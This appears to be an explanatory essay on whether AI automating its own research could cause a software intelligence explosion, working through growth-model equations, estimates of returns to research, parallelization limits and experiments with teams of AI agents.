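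In biology, an answer proposed by AI also has to be tested. In early 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's AI co-scientist why certain virus-like pieces of DNA turn up in many species of bacteria. Within two days the system's top suggestion was that they take tails from different viruses, which his team had confirmed after years of work but had not yet published. *New Scientist* then reported that the system had read a 2023 paper by the same team describing how the DNA takes tails from viruses. The system therefore had a smaller step to make than it first seemed, but the team had still needed experiments to confirm that step.

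### Better data or better algorithms?

Each year, developers need several times less computation to train a model of a given ability. Much of this improvement, which researchers usually call algorithmic progress, may come from better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Qwen3 (2025) has almost the same design as Llama 2 (2023) but does far better on tests. Millidge credits its training data, which is larger and much more similar to the test questions. He admits that he has no detailed evidence, and suggests testing this by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

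*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes such an experiment. It combined publicly known training recipes from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo 2 (2025) with public collections of text from the same years. The resulting models then took ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. The 2025 text cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both at once cut it only about 15-fold, rather than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains, so each improvement saved less computation when the other was already in place.

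The largest of these training runs used about a sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's computation, and this small scale probably makes data look more important relative to model design. A small model has limited capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Much research on model design has also gone into making very large training runs possible, and that benefit does not appear in small runs.

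*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that scale is another source of the gains. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. If this pattern continues, much of the measured progress comes from using one or two old inventions at ever larger scales. Fogelson, a co-author, stresses that the team measured loss rather than test scores and that they do not claim data explains the rest of the progress. Epoch AI thinks that both scale and data matter. It notes that models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

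Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If a model writes thousands of proofs, a program checks them and the next model trains on the correct ones, the improvement comes from both the new data and the method that produced it. What each kind of progress uses up matters more for forecasting than how it is defined. Choosing better text from the web draws on a fixed stock of human writing. Inventions like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, deliver further gains only if training computation keeps growing. Producing synthetic data requires computation and a way to check the results.

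Suppose AI systems take over AI research while the supply of human data stays fixed. If all gains from better text stopped and the small experiment's other rates held, doubling efficiency would take about three years instead of one and a half. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, says much past progress in data came from trying different mixtures and seeing which worked. Automated researchers could run such trials quickly.

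Forethought gives a more general argument that data will not stop a software intelligence explosion:

1. Better software means reaching the same ability with less computation and less data, so progress does not depend on having more data.
2. Researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.
3. Data does get harder to improve once it is better than the best human work, because AI systems have to create it themselves. New techniques also arrive without the textbooks, discussions and code from which models learned the old ones.
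4. These handicaps slow every step by about the same proportion, so if each step would otherwise have been quicker than the last, it still will be.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. If every step takes 50 per cent longer, progress still accelerates. But if each generation needs harder problems whose answers take more work to check, the delay grows with each step and could cancel the acceleration. Forethought would be surprised if the need for data more than doubled the length of the explosion, and notes that data in many fields has already approached the level of human experts, plausibly without slowing progress. It is less confident about the period before AI can do AI research by itself, when a lack of examples of good research judgement could cause a long delay.

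Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list data among several possible limits on the feedback loop, but also cite a 2024 estimate that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data. If so, a fixed supply of data need not hold progress back. But it is hard to tell from such an estimate whether models learned more from each page or developers chose better pages. Gains from choosing better pages get harder to repeat once developers have picked out the best ones.

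## How growth models turn research effort into progress

Growth models are equations that relate how much research people do to how fast technology improves. Economists developed them to explain why economies grow. Forecasters now apply them to AI, where the technology that improves could also do the research.

The models use elasticities to describe how strongly an output responds to an input. An elasticity is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If a farm's harvest has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to fertiliser, one per cent more fertiliser increases the harvest by about 0.5 per cent. If the elasticity is the same at every level of fertiliser, it acts as an exponent, so doubling the fertiliser multiplies the harvest by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

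### The Jones equation

Early growth models implied that an economy with twice as many researchers would grow twice as fast. The economist Charles Jones (not the Jones of the Hex experiments) objected in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold since 1950, while growth had not sped up. His alternative, in the notation of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is

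Ȧ = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and Ȧ is how much it rises per year. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that depends on the units. The duplication parameter λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to research done in parallel. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress per year.

The remaining parameter, β, describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

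Ȧ/A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

If research effort stays the same, each doubling of technology (A) divides its growth rate by 2^β. With β = 0, a fixed team of researchers keeps technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. With β = 1, the growth rate halves every time technology doubles, and with β = 3 it falls to an eighth. So if λ is 1, research effort has to double β times for each doubling of technology to keep growth steady.

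Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end this took 18 times as many researchers. Research effort had doubled about four times and density about 21 times, so β was roughly 0.2. For the American economy, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, and β was about 3.

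### When AI does the research

The chip industry had to hire its researchers, because better chips did not add any. If AI systems do the research, however, R depends on A. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a simplified case. The hardware stays fixed, and the only effect of better software is to let it run more copies of the same AI researcher. At first there is one copy, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the hardware runs two copies.

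Suppose each copy writes one paper a month and the first doubling takes one copy two papers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, two copies need three months for the first of these and four copies need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows down. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, ideas still get harder to find, but the three doublings take two months, then one and a half, then a little over one. Progress speeds up whenever a doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of copies doubles each time.

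The same condition follows from the Jones equation. If software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same hardware, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as technology improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β > 1

This ratio, r, is the return to research. Forethought defines it as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research ever done in the field. Growth is steady if r is 1 and slows down if r is lower. In Solomonoff's version of the feedback argument, every doubling of speed took the same amount of research. This amounts to assuming β is zero, so ideas never get harder to find.

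With λ = 1, one doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Twice as many copies share this work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes the first doubling takes one month, a figure Forethought uses for illustration. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good.

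| r | Work per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 months | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.31 | 1.15 | 21 months | no limit |

The last column comes from adding up a series. For r = 2, the doublings take 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + … months, which sums to 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4. Under the equation, infinitely many doublings therefore happen within 3.4 months, which is the strict meaning of "explosion". With r = 1.2, the software doubles nine times in the first six months and another 25 or so times in the next three, and its modelled level becomes infinite about five days later.

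Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that keeps speeding up without more outside inputs. As long as λ and β stay constant, both require the same condition, because in the Jones equation any growth that keeps accelerating this way reaches infinity in a finite time.

### Physical limits and the first doubling

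No real technology can become infinitely good. A computer of a given size can run only a finite number of different programs, so there is a best one, and r has to fall to zero as researchers approach it. Some parts of the software will reach their limits early. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If this code already achieves half of the chip's maximum speed, its speed can at most double. They also note that a training run may need two kinds of computation, and AI may be good at improving only one of them. If the two cost the same at the start, improving one can never cut the total cost by more than half. In cases like these, progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

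Nobody knows how far away the overall limit is, but comparisons with the brain suggest a good deal of room for improvement. Forethought uses an estimate that the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which adds up to about 10²⁴ over the roughly thirty years it takes to become a productive adult. By early 2025, developers were training the largest models with close to 10²⁶ operations, and the first systems able to automate AI research will probably need far more. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be at least a hundredfold improvement, or between six and seven doublings. However, the estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and the calculation leaves out any abilities provided by evolution that human learning may depend on.

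Whether r is above or below 1 matters less for the speed of takeoff than readers might expect from the word "explosion". At r = 0.83, each doubling takes longer than the last, yet if the first takes one month, software still becomes a thousand times as good in under two years. The length of the first doubling matters at least as much, because every time in the table is proportional to it. If it took six months instead of one, ten doublings would take just over three years at r = 1.2 and just over ten years at r = 0.83. Forethought calculates that a first doubling of three days would lead to about 30 doublings in the first year even at r = 0.9.

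Forethought thinks that software efficiency took roughly six months to double in early 2025, when people did most of the research. It guesses that a very large automated workforce would cut this to a month or two, or to one month if new abilities are counted as well as efficiency. That guess depends on how much additional researchers help when they all work at once, which the value of r alone does not determine.

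### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work, by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If technology improves at a steady rate g_A while effort grows at a steady rate g_R, the growth rate in the Jones equation stays constant only if λ·g_R = β·g_A. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

so the two growth rates are enough to find r without knowing λ or β separately. For chip density, 21 doublings against about four give an r of around 5. Forethought reports a similar figure for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that the figure may be too high, because factories also became cheaper to run through practice and larger scale.

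Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI published estimates for software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They measured effort in computer vision, the part of AI that interprets images, by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Ho and Parker Whitfill published later estimates in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), as did Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Tadepalli collects most of the figures below and adds his own.

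| Field | Source | Method | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | Statistical fit to past gains and research effort | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | The same, with effort measured by authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Efficiency gains compared with research effort | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
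| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Efficiency gains compared with research effort | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models | Cunningham and colleagues | Ratio of two growth rates | about 1 | not given |
| AI on fixed tasks | Tadepalli | Ratio of two growth rates, pooling four sources | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| AI software in general | Davidson and Houlden | Based on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
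| AI software in general | Forethought | Several fields, adjusted upwards | not given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but all the ranges include values below 1 except those for Forethought's own judgement and for one language-model estimate, which starts at 1.07. Erdil and colleagues also found central values of 1.1 for programs that solve linear optimisation problems, 1.6 for game-playing systems and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The game-playing figure measures how much practice a system needs rather than how much computation. The chess programs did not use deep learning, so their low figure may be a poor guide to modern AI.

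Forethought also roughly estimates r for algorithms of every kind. The typical algorithm became about 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of 4. But few programmers invent algorithms, and if the number of people who do grew faster than 7 per cent a year, r would be lower. Forethought advises treating the result with great caution.

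Forethought's range for r, 1 to 4, is higher than most of the measurements because it includes two adjustments. Better training combines with other improvements, such as better prompting and techniques that let a model write faster, which might double r. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Neither adjustment is based on data. Forethought then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow, but it grew quickly during the periods the estimates cover.

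Most of the estimates measure the compute needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can support depends on the compute needed to run each one. In image recognition, training and running efficiency have improved at similar rates. OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and running efficiency every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. Language models may differ, since developers can reduce the compute a model needs to run by using more compute to train it.

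### Why rates of algorithmic progress vary so much

Much of the uncertainty about r comes from its numerator, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold improvement per year. They use threefold, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and assume that research effort also triples each year, so r is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. With the same growth in effort, r would be 0.37 at the low end of the range and 2.1 at the high end.

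The lowest estimate, threefold, covers only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. The highest, tenfold, covers everything developers do, including later training and the software around the model. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual improvements made after pretraining often helped as much as a fivefold increase in training computation, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase, but only on particular kinds of task. Progress measured on those tasks will therefore look much faster than progress in predicting ordinary text. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computation needed to match GPT-2 at predicting ordinary text fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

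Scale accounts for another part of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. They traced a total gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, and Tadepalli reports that changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 2,700-fold of this. The remaining gain is a factor of about 2.6, or 9 per cent a year. If only that part continued on fixed hardware, and research effort grew at the rate Tadepalli assumes, r would be about 0.1.

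Another measure of progress is the price of reaching a fixed test score, which has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. But prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, or train it on far more text than usual. This can make a model ten times cheaper to run, but takes ten to a hundred times as much computation in training. With hardware fixed, that computation would have to come from other uses. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, a second study by Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, at 3.2-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 6.8. Tadepalli gives this figure half the weight in his average, because it is closest to the cost of running a model, and divides the other half equally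 among three estimates based on training.

Efficiency also improves at different rates in different fields. In OpenAI's measurements, the computation needed to train systems to play Go halved every four months, and for the video game Dota it halved every 25 days. Those figures cover short periods when researchers had just begun to work on the problem and large savings were easy to find. Forethought cites a study of algorithms in general, which found that nearly half of algorithm families hardly improved over several decades when applied to large problems, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

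The denominator is uncertain as well, because it depends on who counts as a researcher. Tadepalli notes that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the whole sector has grown by only about 23 per cent a year. If efficiency triples each year, the first rate gives an r of about 1.3 and the second gives more than 5. Leading companies build on research published elsewhere, so their hiring overstates the growth of the effort behind their progress. The sector-wide figure probably includes many people who contribute nothing to that progress. The efficiency and staffing figures also often cover different periods. The threefold estimate uses models from 2012 to 2023, mostly before the hiring boom that these calculations compare it with.

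### How fast and how large an explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden combined these uncertainties in a model of what happens after AI takes over all the research on AI software. The main inputs are how much software progress speeds up at that point, the value of r, which falls as software approaches its limits, and how much room for improvement is left. They estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from growing hardware.

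Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is about ten doublings and ten years is about 33. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings fit into a year even when r is slightly below 1, so the 60 per cent estimate includes some cases in which progress keeps slowing. Fitting 33 doublings into a year requires room for an enormous improvement, and either r above 1 or a first doubling much shorter than a month.

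These probabilities depend on judgements about inputs that nobody can measure well. Within Davidson and Houlden's range for r, each doubling could take anywhere from about 60 per cent as long as the last to nearly three times as long. The initial speed-up is also a guess, because no company has yet handed all of its AI research to AI.

### Thorstad's objection and β

Thorstad objects to the whole feedback argument by comparing research to fishing, where the easy catches go first. He concludes that even if better machines do the research, its growing difficulty will offset their added ability, and progress will slow.

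Supporters of the growth models can reply that β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In Forethought's second example, the number of papers per doubling rises by half each time, but progress still accelerates because the number of copies doubles. Chip research became 18 times less productive over four decades, yet its r was about 5. To refute an explosion, a critic therefore has to show that ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.

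For the American economy, β is about 3. If AI research became harder at that rate, each doubling would take four times as long as the one before, and Thorstad would be right that progress would slow. He would also be right if AI software behaved like computer chess, although the slowdown would be mild. Most estimates for computer vision and language models fall on the other side of the threshold, where each doubling takes less time than the last, but they are too close to the threshold to be sure.

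Thorstad's earlier argument about transistors also applies to the comparison with chips. An r of 5 means that transistor density doubles five times for each doubling of effort, but a chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as useful for every purpose. r would be lower if it were based on usefulness. Software efficiency largely avoids this problem, because when software needs half the computation, twice as many AI researchers can run on the same hardware, and they can be counted without a scale of intelligence. The problem returns when Forethought includes new abilities. Forethought counts a new ability as a doubling if the ability adds as much to research output as doubling the number of copies would, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

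The reply also assumes that β will stay about the same. In chip manufacturing, β was steady enough for density to keep doubling for more than forty years. The record for AI is much shorter, and the data behind the most widely used estimate for language models end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

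## How far research can be divided among many workers

A company that builds a second factory identical to its first can make twice as many cars, but a second research team identical to the first may only repeat the same discovery. A second copy of a design adds almost nothing, because every factory can already use the first. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from this difference. Additional researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful tasks at the same time and somebody can combine the results.

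### What λ measures

In the Jones equation, the duplication parameter λ describes how much additional researchers help when they work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. That doubles the rate if λ = 1, raises it by 41 per cent if λ = 0.5 and leaves it unchanged if λ = 0. In Thorstad's fishing pond analogy, β describes how fast the fish run out over the years, while λ describes how much the anglers get in one another's way on a single afternoon.

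Although r determines whether progress accelerates, λ affects how sharply. With fixed hardware, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r). If r = 2 and λ = 1, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last. If λ is 0.5 instead, each takes 84 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the modelled level of software becomes infinite after 3.4 months when λ = 1 and after 6.3 months when λ = 0.5.

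A low λ also means that shrinking the workforce slows progress less. Suppose developers permanently assign a share θ of their automated researchers to other work, such as safety. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) calculates that this multiplies the time until the explosion by (1 − θ)^(−λ). Reassigning nine researchers in ten makes the wait ten times as long if λ = 1, but only about three times as long if λ = 0.5.

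Forecasters have mostly had to choose λ by judgement. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model used 0.7 as its central value, and lowering that to 0.1 delayed full automation by about five years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing growth by the number of researchers, which assumes λ = 1. Studies of patents suggest lower values. The economist Samuel Kortum reported in 1993 that estimates of the elasticity of patents with respect to research effort ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. But companies don't patent everything they discover, and one patent can be worth thousands of times as much as another.

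Long records of growth don't help much in estimating λ, because they mainly reveal the ratio of λ to β. If research effort grows steadily, λ = 1 with β = 0.5 predicts the same growth as λ = 0.5 with β = 0.25. A third possible reason why many more researchers did not raise economic growth is that a larger economy makes more kinds of product, so each product gets no more researchers than before. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a split between growth theorists who hold this view and those who follow Jones in concluding that ideas get harder to find.

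### Ten times as many or ten times as fast

If λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers make 10^0.5 (about 3.2) times as much progress per year. If instead the original researchers and all their experiments ran ten times as fast, ten years of progress would take one year, whatever the value of λ.

| λ | Progress with ten times as many researchers | Researchers needed to match a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
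| 1 | 10 times | 10 times as many |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 27 times as many |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times as many |
| 0.3 | 2 times | about 2,150 times as many |

The comparison assumes that everything in the research speeds up. If only the thinking does, Amdahl's law limits the gain. When 30 per cent of the time is spent waiting for experiments, thinking ten times faster speeds up research by a factor of 2.7. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers speed it up by a factor of 3.2, provided that they have ten times as much equipment. Under the same conditions, adding researchers gives the larger speed-up once waiting takes up more than about 24 per cent of the time.

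Anthropic's fast mode runs a model 2.5 times as fast for the hourly price of five standard copies. If λ = 0.5, five standard copies would make 2.2 times as much progress as one, so the fast copy would be the better buy. The five standard copies would be better value if λ were above about 0.57.

Another assumption is that a researcher with more time keeps making progress, which current AI agents often fail to do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents running a 27-billion-weight model up to 12 hours to write a program that sorts the items in a network into categories. A single agent scored 52.0 on average after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared notes for six hours used as much computation as the single agent did in twelve, and scored about five points higher. An agent twice as fast would have done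 the same twelve hours of work in six, so it would still have scored lower than the pair.

Part of the problem may be that agents get stuck in their own earlier reasoning. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), teams stopped improving as their sessions grew, and letting each agent make 30 more proposals gained only 1.4 per cent. Teams did better when agents periodically started fresh sessions. A faster agent could presumably do this too, so the result may reflect how people run agents today more than the value of speed.

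Whether an intelligence explosion occurs therefore depends partly on how developers use better software. If they use it to run more copies, progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If they could turn it entirely into speed, for experiments as well as thinking, the growth rate would be proportional to A^(1−β), and progress would accelerate whenever β was below 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, r is 0.83, so progress would slow down if developers ran more copies but accelerate if they increased speed. Davidson's 2023 model did not distinguish between the two and raised all research effort to the power 0.7, even when the extra effort came from AI tools that made the same people faster.

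### Trammell's ceiling

A λ below 1 makes additional researchers less useful but never useless. If λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers make a thousand times as much progress, and a trillion times as many make a million times as much. Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this cannot be right. His argument runs:

1. In standard growth models, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress at once.
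2. But no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.
3. So at any given time, the available tools and methods limit how much research effort can be put to use. Effective research is either the raw effort or this limit, whichever is smaller.
4. In the past, raw effort was usually the smaller of the two.
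5. Once AI does the research, raw effort could grow so fast that the limit becomes the smaller one.
6. Progress then depends on how fast people and AI systems can raise the limit.

Trammell calls the tools and methods that set the limit "parallelization technology". For the factory, this could be a simulator accurate enough to let engineers test many changes at once. For AI research, it includes software that coordinates teams of agents. Below the limit, λ applies as usual, and above it another researcher adds nothing.

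He describes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the automated workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than ideas get harder to find, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth will not keep accelerating.

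The table shows these cases with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so r is 2. The workforce starts at the ceiling and doubles each time software does, and the first doubling takes a month. In the last row, the ceiling rises even more slowly.

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 0.84 | 5.2 months | 6.3 months |
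| 1.7 times | 0.91 | 6.8 months | 11.4 months |
| 1.41 times | 1 | 10 months | no limit |
| 1.2 times | 1.09 | 15 months | no limit |

All four rows have the same r, so we cannot use past growth rates to tell them apart if raw effort was always the scarcer input. But even in the last row, software becomes a thousand times as good in a little over a year. A slowly rising ceiling could prevent lasting acceleration and still allow a fast takeoff if the first doubling is short enough.

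The factory example shows that a ceiling exists, but not where it is. Ten minutes is an extreme deadline, and the ceiling would not matter if it were far above anything a real AI company could reach. Some forecasts also allow for heavy losses from dividing research among many workers. If automation multiplies a leading developer's research workforce at least a thousandfold, as Chan and colleagues expect, and software efficiency then doubles up to six times as fast, as Forethought guesses, λ is at most about 0.26, well below the 0.7 in Davidson's earlier model. Trammell's ceiling is therefore a stronger objection to what such forecasts assume about later growth than to their initial speed-up. He expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but argues that the usual evidence for it, especially for its timing, is incomplete.

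### Experiments that take a fixed number of steps

One source of the ceiling is the serial depth of experiments, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Training makes many small updates to a model's weights, and each update starts from the weights left by the last. More chips let developers use more text for each update, but beyond a certain amount the extra text hardly improves the update. A training run of 500,000 updates at five seconds each lasts 29 days. With a hundred times as many researchers and chips, a hundred such runs could happen at once, but each would still last 29 days. If the design of each run depends on the result of the one before, five runs take almost five months.

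Researchers have to use early results to decide what to try next, because they can't try everything at once. As Trammell points out, a model with ten trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each weight could only be 0 or 1. No computer could store or test them all.

Parallel workers can often shorten a chain of research steps. SkyPilot, which makes software for running programs on cloud computers, gave an AI agent 16 GPUs to improve the training script of a small language model. The agent tested six model widths at the same time and picked the best, which took one round of experiments instead of six. Spending more money can also help. In 2020, Covid vaccine makers overlapped their trial phases and started production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They finished in under a year instead of several, but they still had to wait until enough trial volunteers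 had fallen ill.

AI researchers do most of their experiments on small models, which they can train in minutes or hours. How much of their work must be done in sequence therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. A company may need only one long training run for each new model if the predictions are good, but it may need several in a row if some methods show their value only at full size, as the Transformer's growing advantage at larger sizes suggests.

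Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a limit from the time it takes to turn research into a new model. Suppose each gain in AI's research ability leads to a further gain m times as large when the next model is ready, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. However much research happens in between, the gains can't grow faster than m-fold per development cycle, or at a continuous rate of ln m/τ, where τ is the length of the cycle. With m = 2 and a six-month cycle, they can grow at most fourfold a year. Burtsev assumes six months for his examples and has no measurement of m. Some improvements, such as better software around an existing model, reach the AI researchers much sooner than a new model. Burtsev notes that the limits Trammell describes could take effect before this one.

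### Plans that have to differ

Coordination is the other source of the ceiling. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can think of a million different things worth doing, learn from one another's results and combine their work. The experiments with teams of agents showed that copies of a model often make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about quantum mechanics, might have advanced it faster than a hundred Einsteins.

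People still do some of the coordinating in the largest projects. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers managed several groups of agents working on the Navier–Stokes equations. The researchers chose each group's version of the problem, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another. Agents could message only others in their own group, and the group that produced the proof had roughly 10,000 agents.

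Automated researchers may still be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start out trained and can share context, code and experiment logs directly. Anthropic, which has built teams of Claude agents that propose and test ideas in AI safety research, describes them as far easier and cheaper to scale than human teams. Trammell accepts that replacing people with AI could raise the ceiling, but he expects only one large jump, after which the workforce could reach the ceiling again.

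Later systems may get around the ceiling in other ways. A researcher with better judgement about which experiments to run makes more progress without extra colleagues, and Trammell thinks AI systems could improve at this much faster than people do. Developers might also train copies to differ from one another more than people do, which would reduce the mistakes they share. Genewein and colleagues consider it "a strong assumption" that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would make almost no difference. Trammell doesn't assume this, since he expects them to speed up research greatly at first.

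Research can also raise the limit on how much parallel workers can get done. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes more than a thousand simultaneous agent sessions that tried to make programs run faster on GPUs. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only 13 per cent of the time, because each agent reserved one while still preparing its program. More agents would probably have made the queues longer. After engineers moved the preparation out of the reserved time and made other changes, the same GPUs tested 3.6 times as many programs an hour.

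Coordination can also become more efficient. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the coordinating agent used at most 0.5 per cent of all tokens, compared with 8 to 11 per cent for the coordinator in a rival system. These improvements came from ordinary engineering. Trammell replies that raising the ceiling is a research problem like any other, so it also has serial steps and needs coordination. His three cases differ in whether the ceiling can rise as fast as a workforce that doubles every month or two.

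### Measuring the returns to larger teams

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. Researchers could see at what size the agents start to repeat one another's work, and how far better coordination tools raise that size. He suggests using the NanoGPT speedrun as a test problem. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, and contestants cut the time on eight GPUs from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes by late 2025. In his longer paper on the subject, he also proposes studying the contest's history. If most of the improvements work independently, people could have found them at the same time, but if many help only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order.

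Such experiments have to separate duplicated work from the growing difficulty of the problem. If ten times as many agents improve a score only slightly, they may have repeated one another's work, or there may have been little left to improve. The formula in *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on agents that do machine-learning research, accounts for this difficulty because extra agents and extra hours both bring smaller gains as the score approaches 100.

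One way around this is to measure how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same result. In the Jones equation, a team with N times as many researchers gets there N^λ times as fast, whatever the value of β. *Agensh* (2026) allows a rough estimate of λ. It had agents try to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. A team of eight agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests when checked after 90 minutes, and a team of 128 had done so when checked after 30 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which gives a λ of about 0.4. The checks were too far apart for a precise figure, and copying an existing program requires few new ideas.

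SkyPilot's agent reached its best result in about 8 hours with 16 GPUs, compared with about 72 hours in a simulation of running one experiment at a time. That gives a λ of about 0.8. But SkyPilot had an interest in the outcome, and the comparison changed the number of simultaneous experiments while the number of researchers stayed at one.

Counting experiments instead of results makes large teams look better. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents completed 7.4 to 8 times as many trials an hour as one. This would put λ near 0.9 if every trial were equally useful, but some trials may have tested nearly the same idea.

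Very large teams have had mixed results. In *Agensh*, one agent passed 34 per cent of the pandoc tests in six hours, 128 agents passed 51 per cent and 1,024 agents passed 55 per cent, so the last eightfold increase added four points. Wang and colleagues tried single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks. On all four, the team of 100 scored lower than the team of 64, even though the agents could post notes to one another at any time. Ten separate teams of ten did 8 to 30 per cent better than one team of 100.

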